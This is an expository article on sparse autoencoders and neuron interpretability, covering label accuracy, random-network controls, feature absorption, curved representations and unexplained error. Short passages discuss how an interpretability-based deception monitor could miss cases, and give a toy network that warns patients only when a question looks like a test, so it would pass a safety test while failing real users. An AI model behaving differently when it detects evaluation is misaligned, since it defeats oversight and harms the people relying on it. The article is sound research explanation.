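To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people some of the texts that had failed to activate their latents, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real ones. The imitations were good, so the latents were missing cases. Only about 6% of the well-scored latents did this badly, but the researchers had first removed nearly four fifths of the SAE's latents for being rarely active or for becoming inactive when the surrounding text was cut short. They acknowledge that this may have favoured simpler latents.

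Some latents are hard to label by the text that activates them, but easier to describe by their effect on the output. EleutherAI found one that was active on a seemingly meaningless assortment of function words and punctuation marks, but it made the model more likely to write "she" and "her". Paulo and colleagues found another that pushed the model towards words related to reputation. They also found that latents with poor fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. So a low fuzzing score doesn't show that a latent is meaningless.

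The labeller can also run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, tests them, and revises the label. One latent had a standard label about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that whether the text was in informal French mattered most.

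A revised label beat the original for between 64% and 83% of latents, depending on the language model used. But each original competed against up to four revised labels. With four, a revised label would win about 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. The French example is better evidence that experiments help.

### Labels that depend on the choice of text

A label can also fail because all the texts, including those in the test, come from the same source. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before automatic labelling became popular. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activated its neurons most strongly. A neuron could seem to stand for a single simple concept in one collection of text and for something else in another. One neuron showed three different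 patterns in three collections. The same thing happened with directions that combined several neurons, so studying directions instead doesn't avoid the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the mistaken labels partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts. Any common collection of texts contains only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows. If a neuron responds to some complicated property, the sentences in one collection that have this property may all happen to be about the same topic, so a researcher may label the neuron with that topic instead. Testing the label on held-out sentences from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake.

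More recently, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to repeat Anthropic's results with public tools (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

In layer 18, the researchers found a latent whose label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was mostly accurate. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese versions of the same passage, though it missed some rarer words such as "portafilter". In layer 29, they found another latent, labelled "references to coffee", that was also active on "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff", whatever came next. When they suppressed this latent and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

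Ronge and colleagues take this as a problem for the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. But the latent behaved quite consistently. The label was wrong, and "words beginning with coff" would have been a good one. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so most ordinary texts that activate this latent are presumably about coffee, and the original label would probably pass a test on ordinary text.

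The researchers found other labels that were too narrow in the same way. A "Morocco" latent was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and a latent for exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on a photographer's exposure settings. The label "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was both too narrow and too broad. Its latent was active after "cup of" even when the cup held poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another latent, labelled as being about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

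Even labels that are roughly right may not distinguish one latent from another. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should have fit it best. After they rescaled the activations to make them comparable, the latent with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five cases.

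Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such failures are. Other latents they describe, for regret, for phrases such as "would have" and for making lists, fitted their labels well. Their examples are enough to show that nobody should rely on a single label without testing it on texts where it is likely to fail.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

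Even a true label may not be evidence of anything a model has learned. Researchers test how often this happens with null models, which lack the property being studied. If a null model gets the same score as the real one, the score can't be evidence that the real model has that property.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used open models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, another randomised everything except the trained token vectors, and a third used the model's weights from before training. They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

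The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the word "coffee" had a different vector each time. In this control, the labels did hardly better than chance.

A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time the word "coffee" appears, and enough of that vector probably survives the random layers for an SAE to find a latent that is active only on "coffee". The label "the word coffee" would be true of this latent, even though the network has never learned anything about coffee.

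Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In the trained models, latents responded to increasingly varied tokens in later layers, while latents in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few.

The result caused some alarm when a first version appeared in early 2025. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, compares it to a study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Several people in the thread thought the scoring was at fault. One argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to label, since the scorer only has to look for the token. Someone quoted in the thread predicted that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection than those from trained networks.

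Bricken and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in 2023, when they ran an SAE on a randomised version of their one-layer model. They found many single-token latents. They also found latents that were active on seemingly arbitrary bits of recognisable material, such as computer code, and couldn't make much sense of these.

Individual latents can also be hard to explain except as a result of training. The misspelled-variable latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, depends on a distinction between code and English that random weights would be very unlikely to produce. Heap and colleagues accept all this, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They reject the use of a high average score as evidence of learned concepts, and their critics mostly agree with them on that point.

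### Labels from SAEs that are partly random

A good score could also come from the SAE rather than the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added up about 20 at a time to make activation vectors. They then trained four popular types of SAE on these vectors, giving each the ideal settings of exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

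In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types recovered about 71% of the variation in the activations, a little more than the minimum of 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. But three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every vector, found 43%.

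An SAE can rebuild the data with the wrong features because, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, there are a huge number of ways to add up 20 of them, and some will come close to almost any vector. Recovering the right features is still possible, since TopK found 99.9% of them when all the features were equally common. The other types of SAE found almost none in that case, despite recovering about 67% of the variation. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones don't, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

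Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values. They mostly used activations from Gemma 2 2B. One version had random decoder directions that training couldn't change. In a softer version, the directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. A third version had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only each latent's activation threshold and what it contributed to the rebuilt vector.

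A language model scored the labels by judging whether each of 100 snippets activated a latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. For one type of SAE, the normal version scored 0.90 and the soft version 0.88. In reconstruction, the soft version recovered 79% of the variation, close to the 85% recovered by a normal SAE of another type.

The finding that labels score equally well on "random" SAEs is weaker than it first appears. The soft version is far from random, since a direction can learn a good deal by turning 37 degrees. More importantly, a label score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the two versions with random decoder directions still had fully trained encoders. Only the version with random encoder weights removes most of the learning that a label score could detect, and its labels did much worse, with only about 30% of the latents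 scoring above 0.7.

Other tests are easier to pass by luck, because among more than 70,000 latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. When the researchers picked the single latent that best detected a concept such as positive sentiment, the SAE with random encoder weights reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a normal SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type should show it clearly beats the partly random versions. For labels, the soft version is the most troubling case. Its latents were active on recognisable topics, and their labels predicted when they were active almost as well as a normal SAE's labels did. Yet each latent's direction in the model's activation space was close to one the researchers had picked at random.

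## Are the features the network's own units, and how much is missing?

The experiments with partly random SAEs show that a latent can have an accurate label even when its direction depends heavily on chance. So we still need to know whether latents are the units the network computes with. How much of a layer's activity they cover is a separate question, because a printout of every neuron's value would cover all of the activity without explaining any of it, and a list of the network's real units could still leave most of it out.

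Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would settle both questions by finding a set of units that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set canonical. SAEs seem to fall short on all three criteria.

### Splitting and absorption

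When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the public SAEs that Google trained for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another detected those that start with a capital "L", where a single latent could have covered both. The split is mostly harmless, since anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both latents.

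Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, is a worse problem. Another of these SAEs has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" and is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". The SAE also has a latent for "short", whose direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt vector.

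The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of λ × (1 + 1), or 2λ. A single latent that points diagonally between the two directions can rebuild the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction, along with an S latent that does not activate on "short". The S latent then activates on words that start with S except "short", an exception nobody would guess from the texts that activate it.

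Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't get rid of it.

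Gemma seems to represent the first letter more simply than the SAEs do. An ordinary probe detected first letters better than the best latent in any of the SAEs. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" latent made its answer much worse. But switching it off made no significant difference if they first removed the latent's "starts with S" component. The model was relying on the general "starts with S" direction, which the SAE had split across latents in a way that lowered its training loss. Absorption may also explain some of the missed cases that Tian and colleagues found in latents with good labels. If a latent for deception had similar gaps, a monitor built on it would miss those cases.

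### SAEs that disagree with each other

To compare SAEs of different sizes, Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that made the rebuilt vectors more accurate carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made them less accurate carried information the smaller SAE already represented, which was then counted twice. In one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart (within about 45 degrees) in an SAE half the size. Adding such latents generally improved the smaller SAE, which showed that it was incomplete.

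Larger SAEs miss less, but their latents are less likely to be atomic. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they contain no new information.

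Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the latents' directions rather than on the model's activations. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein, so the model may still have an Einstein unit, but the results do show that an SAE's latents aren't reliably the smallest meaningful pieces.

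SAEs of the same size also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched each latent in one with its best counterpart in the other. Only 30% of the latents had a close match for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

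Many of the unmatched latents had sensible labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but the other SAE had no similar latent. On average, though, latents that appeared in more SAEs were easier to label. SAEs with the older ReLU design and sparsity penalty agreed with each other much more than TopK SAEs did. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with SAE size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

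Some evidence now suggests that the latents that vary between runs are unimportant, which would make the variation less worrying. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable ones were mostly active on rare fragments of words, punctuation and the like. Switching them off did much less damage to the rebuilt vectors and to the model's predictions than switching off the stable ones, even though the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely they are active.

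The unstable latents also had some structure. Their directions were concentrated in a part of the space that stayed much the same from run to run, as if each SAE used different axes for the same subspace. This part had about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, though, so the agreement is rather loose. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from many runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After some further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a normal SAE.

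Researchers can probably get more consistent lists of features without giving up much accuracy. But consistency is weak evidence that the network uses those features as units, because the loss rewards absorption, and independently trained SAEs presumably often absorb the same features. An SAE can also work well even if another training run would find different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

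### What activations alone can't show

A more basic reason to doubt that SAEs find the network's own units is that an SAE uses only a layer's activations, with no information about what the rest of the network does with them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that such methods tend to find "features of the activations" rather than features of the model.

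A small version of one of its examples shows the difference. Three neurons receive a number x and compute

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

The next layer reads only the sum h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃. For x = 1, 2 and 3 this gives 1, 4 and 9, so the network is approximating x². Nothing in the activations singles out this combination. An SAE is trained to reconstruct all three neurons' values, and it would probably learn latents for different ranges of x. Even if their labels were perfectly accurate, we wouldn't know from them that the network was squaring a number, though we could see it immediately from the output weights.

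The colours and shapes raise the same problem. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the network's units are "blue" and "square". If later layers respond to particular combinations, the units may include "blue square". The activations could be identical in both cases. Because activations are calculated from the text, they can also reflect patterns in it that the model never uses.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a forum post, gives a hypothetical example of why this could matter for safety. An SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent for strategic deception. But the model might have no such unit, and its deception might come from a broader feature for power dynamics that happened to produce one cluster of activations in these games. A monitor that tracked only the deception latent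 would then miss deception that the broader feature produced in other settings. The mistake would be hard to spot by checking the latent's label on more games.

One reply is that researchers can intervene on a latent. If the output changes as expected, the model is probably sensitive to something in that direction. This is a good way to catch latents with no effect, but it doesn't distinguish the model's own unit from a direction that merely overlaps with it. A commenter on the Apollo post suggested choosing latents partly by their effect on the output. The reply was that this concedes the point, because it uses more than the activations. The post recommends giving the methods more information, such as activations from several layers or the model's weights. In the comments, a co-author agreed that the argument doesn't prove the standard approach hopeless, which is why the title includes the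 word "may".

### Features that are curves

SAEs also build in the assumption that a feature is a single direction, along which it can only be more or less active. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses the strongest form of this idea, that any mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into directions that each have a specific function. The days of the week are a well-studied problem for this hypothesis.

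In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. If the circle were perfect and the days evenly spaced, each day would be about 51 degrees further round than the one before. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, could describe this circle, as could seven latents, one for each day.

| Day | Position | Four latents | Seven latents |
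|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | right | Monday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | right, up | Tuesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | up, left | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | up, left | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | left, down | Friday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | left, down | Saturday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | right, down | Sunday |

Both sets of latents rebuild every position exactly. The seven are much easier to label, but their labels don't show that the days form a cycle. The "up" latent is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which would look like an odd assortment to anyone who didn't know about the circle. Yet the circle makes it easy to see how a network could compute the day three days from now by rotating the position three steps.

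Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface, though they admit that in this field the word is "partly hope".) Besides the circle of days, they found curved arrangements for colours, ages, temperatures and years. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position for one day to that for the next, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does. Most of the team work at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural geometry*, a series of articles from May 2026, Goodfire also reports that part of the same model does addition by manipulating circular representations of numbers, which would mean that at least some of the network's own units are circles.

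An SAE can represent a curve in three ways. It can use a small, fixed set of latents as coordinates, like the four in the table. It can give each stretch of the curve its own latent, like the seven. Or it can fall in between, with many overlapping latents that each cover a different stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They trained five types of SAE on Llama and found dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that indicated the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. The labels are reasonable, but no single latent represents temperature as a whole.

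This would explain some of the trouble with SAEs. There are many equally good ways to cover a circle with overlapping latents, so SAEs trained from different random starts could easily learn different latents. Steering with a single latent may also push the activations off the curve. In the table, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from any day. Moving around the circle instead would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

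Bhalla and colleagues stress that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve these shapes, because the rebuilt vectors lie close to the real ones, but it spreads the shapes over many latents. So they looked for groups of latents that tend to be active together or exclude each other, and plotted the activations that each group accounts for. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour without anyone specifying them in advance, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked much worse. The researchers call their method a workaround because it depends on latents that were not designed to form groups, and they would prefer tools that look for curves and surfaces directly.

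### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE rebuilds only part of a layer's activations. To find out how much the rest matters, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's rebuilt version, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss recovered, which can be misleading. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which rises to 3.35 with the rebuilt activations and to 10 with the layer's activations set to zero. The SAE has recovered 6.65 of the 7 points, or 95%. But the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token has fallen from 5.0% to 3.5%, which would be a large decline in performance for a language model. The score is high because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage. The score also depends on the comparison. Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE for GPT-2 recovered 91.5% of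 the loss compared with zeroing the layer, but 87.6% compared with replacing its activations with their average.

In 2024, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in one layer's activations unexplained. In the same year, the OpenAI team that scaled SAEs up to GPT-4 found that the error levels off above zero as SAEs get larger.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what this leftover consists of. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active at a time, the following formula fitted the share of the variation that an SAE with W latents leaves unexplained:

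unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

| Latents | Unexplained share on this trend |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| No limit | 18.6% |

Making the SAE 64 times larger, from the first row to the third, removes less than a third of the error. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that the trend continues far beyond any SAE tested.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error from the original activation vector with a linear function, in which each number in the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They could predict about half of the error, which would not be possible if it were random noise. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the Gemma layer, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the variation however large the SAE was. If the fitted trend holds, even an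 SAE of unlimited size would leave this 12% and about another 6% of linear error.

The two parts seem to differ in kind. The linear error shrinks as SAEs grow, so it probably includes ordinary features that a larger SAE would find. When the researchers trained new SAEs on the errors themselves, the one trained on nonlinear error was less accurate and its latents were harder to interpret, which suggests that nonlinear error contains few undiscovered features of the usual kind. Nobody knows what it does contain, but it is not irrelevant noise, since both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

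The errors also aren't spread evenly over the text. Small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. A catalogue of features of any size could therefore work well on most text but repeatedly fail on the same kinds of passage.

SAEs have improved since 2024. Allowing more latents to be active reduces even the nonlinear error, and Engels and colleagues reduced it further by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model. Bhalla and colleagues could restrict their study to SAEs that recovered more than 85% of the variation in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, though this isn't directly comparable with 65% for the much more capable Claude 3 Sonnet. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean better predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a newer type of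 SAE that rebuilds activations more accurately than TopK but had mixed results, compared with another recent type, on how well the model predicts text afterwards.

Researchers can also keep the error from distorting their experiments. If they switch off a latent and insert the rebuilt vector into the model, they remove both the latent and the unexplained part, so the measured effect mixes the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how to isolate the latent's effect by adding the error back after the edit, but the unexplained part then continues to contribute to the output.

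### Whether several lists can all be right

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about an SAE: that it recovers the intended features, that its labels are accurate, that it identifies computations the model uses, and that it is useful for some task. Establishing one doesn't establish the others. For real language models, even the first is hard to check, because there is no agreed list of true features.

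Many researchers respond that there may be no single right list of features, and that several could be useful. Leask and colleagues suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. A commenter on the Apollo post argued that it doesn't matter whether the model has a "red" unit or a "red square" unit, because models don't use human concepts and our job is to translate. On this view, the effect of "red" on a later layer is the combined effect of "red square" and "red circle", so neither list misrepresents the model.

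*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides some support for this view. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then hands a drink to someone. The model should fill in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model keeps track of the two names and their order. The researchers calculated a reference direction for each of these from labelled examples, then compared how well the SAEs and the reference directions performed, without requiring the SAEs' latents to match those directions. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind let them edit the names about as effectively as the reference directions did. So a list of features can differ from the reference and still give good control, at least on a narrow task that researchers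 already understand.

How well the reply holds up depends on the standard of understanding. It seems right if the standard is predicting outputs on familiar kinds of text, since either the list of colours and shapes or the list of combinations is enough to predict what the model will do with a blue square. But the list of combinations has no entry for a combination that was missing from the SAE's training data, such as a green triangle. If the network really processes colour and shape separately, someone with the list of colours and shapes can still predict how it will treat the green triangle. The network's own units are therefore better for predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

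The lists also differ when researchers intervene. To remove "red" using the list of combinations, they have to find and switch off every latent that includes it, and absorption shows how easy it is to miss one. The lists differ greatly under the compression standard too, because ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, and each further property multiplies the number of combinations.

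One of the Apollo post's authors raised a sharper objection in the same discussion. A model's neurons also contain all of its features, with no reconstruction error, and in principle we could find the features by studying how the rest of the network uses the neurons. If that is enough to make a list acceptable, we never needed SAEs. The commenter answered that people can read latents much more easily than neurons. That is true, and a good reason to use SAEs for exploring a model. But with this answer the commenter defends latents as a translation for human readers, and gives up the claim that they are the parts the network works with.

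Having several lists to choose from also doesn't reduce the unexplained activity, unless one of them leaves less out. Detecting a particular topic may not require the missing activity, but rebuilding the layer from its latents does. So does ruling out that the model is doing something dangerous, because a computation that no latent represents won't appear in any of the lists.

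## If every unit had a correct label, would the network be understood?

Suppose researchers had a catalogue of every unit a network actually uses, each with a correct label. They could still be completely wrong about what the model will do, as two toy networks show.

Both networks have a unit a labelled "medical question" and a unit b labelled "looks like a test", each of which is either 0 or 1. Both also have an output that makes the model urge the user to see a doctor. This output is ReLU(a + b − 1) in Network P and ReLU(a − b) in Network Q.

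| a: medical question | b: looks like a test | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Units a and b have the same correct labels in both networks, but the networks behave in opposite ways on medical questions. Network P gives the warning only when the question looks like a test, so it would pass a safety test and then give real patients no warning. Network Q would fail the test but warn real patients.

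The output is a unit too, so a correct label for it, such as "medical question that looks like a test", would explain the network's behaviour. But researchers usually label a unit by reading the text that makes it active. If one medical question in 10,000 looks like a test, Network Q's output is active on the other 9,999, and "medical question" is an almost perfect label for it, even though it is wrong about the one case that matters. In a large model, many units also tend to push towards the same answer, so there may be no single unit whose label would include the condition.

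Reading the weights settles the question, since b has a weight of +1 in P and −1 in Q. That's easy with two units, but a million units form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would finish the pairs in about six days and the groups of three in about 5,300 years. The task isn't necessarily hopeless, because most of these combinations presumably don't matter and the weights rule out many of them. But researchers would need some way of knowing which combinations to check.

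### The case that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic recent argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire put online on 15 October 2026. He argues that researchers don't need an SAE or any other second model to untangle a network, because most of its neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata helped produce the evidence he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons famous, and he started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

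The most famous of these neurons, 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. Cammarata returned to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing the neuron might be responding to, and within seconds saw that it was a V shape. The neuron is also active on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata first wrote that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker, because a neuron that detects cats and cars by their V shape need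 not respond to every V.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence than the V shape. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. He blames an outdated architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data but with modern improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, rather than the mixed ones we would expect if networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of room.

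Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mess comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, although the first and last patterns have almost nothing in common. Apparent exceptions can also turn out to fit. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on some web addresses in an encoded format. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.

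He backs this up with audits of two language models. As Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, he took a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's neurons and reckons that about 70% have one main meaning. The OpenAI project had managed to interpret only 1.7% in 2023. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (Neurons in recent models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and each sign is a pole.)

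The essay's boldest claim is that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand. Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the answers that cross it. If we know what a neuron's inputs mean and what later neurons do with its output, few descriptions of it will fit. He also finds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. So it might be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the part we care about most, such as deception.

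In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. They found that the model depends mostly on its strongest activations, that most neurons have few distinct roles, and that labels can predict a good deal of what a neuron does. Other teams have also returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE latents, although SAEs were meant to give sparser descriptions.

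### From readable neurons to an understood network

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and says it is "highly speculative" that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far.

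Anyone who wants to conclude from readable neurons that we can understand the network needs something like these premises:

1. Each neuron has one job.
2. The neuron's label captures everything it contributes.
3. The jobs combine in a way that people can read.
4. Somebody can check the combinations.

The evidence for them is uneven, and the essay's critics mostly disagree with different ones.

### One job per neuron

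According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The do-it-yourself neuron illustrates the problem, since it links two letters to a phrase that doesn't contain them. If that counts as one meaning, it's not obvious what would count as two, because almost any two ideas can be connected by some chain of associations.

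Counting poles also makes the Qwen figure look better. A neuron that responded to the Titanic when positive and to something unrelated when negative would count as two successes, even though it has two unrelated meanings. thezvi also points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The GPT-2 XL audit at least uses the same model as the 2023 project, and its sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But Cammarata now judges whether a neuron has one main meaning, whereas the old figure came from scoring automatic labels.

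Cammarata concedes much of this. He writes that the percentages depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Of the neurons he has studied more closely, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures if one considers only strong activations, but he says these samples are fairly small. He doesn't think much depends on the exact number.

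He's probably right about that. A neuron with three known functions is almost as useful to a researcher as a neuron with one, as long as the label lists all three and we can tell which one applies. Tigges and colleagues work this way, grouping a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but this matters little if the modes are few and known.

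### What a label leaves out

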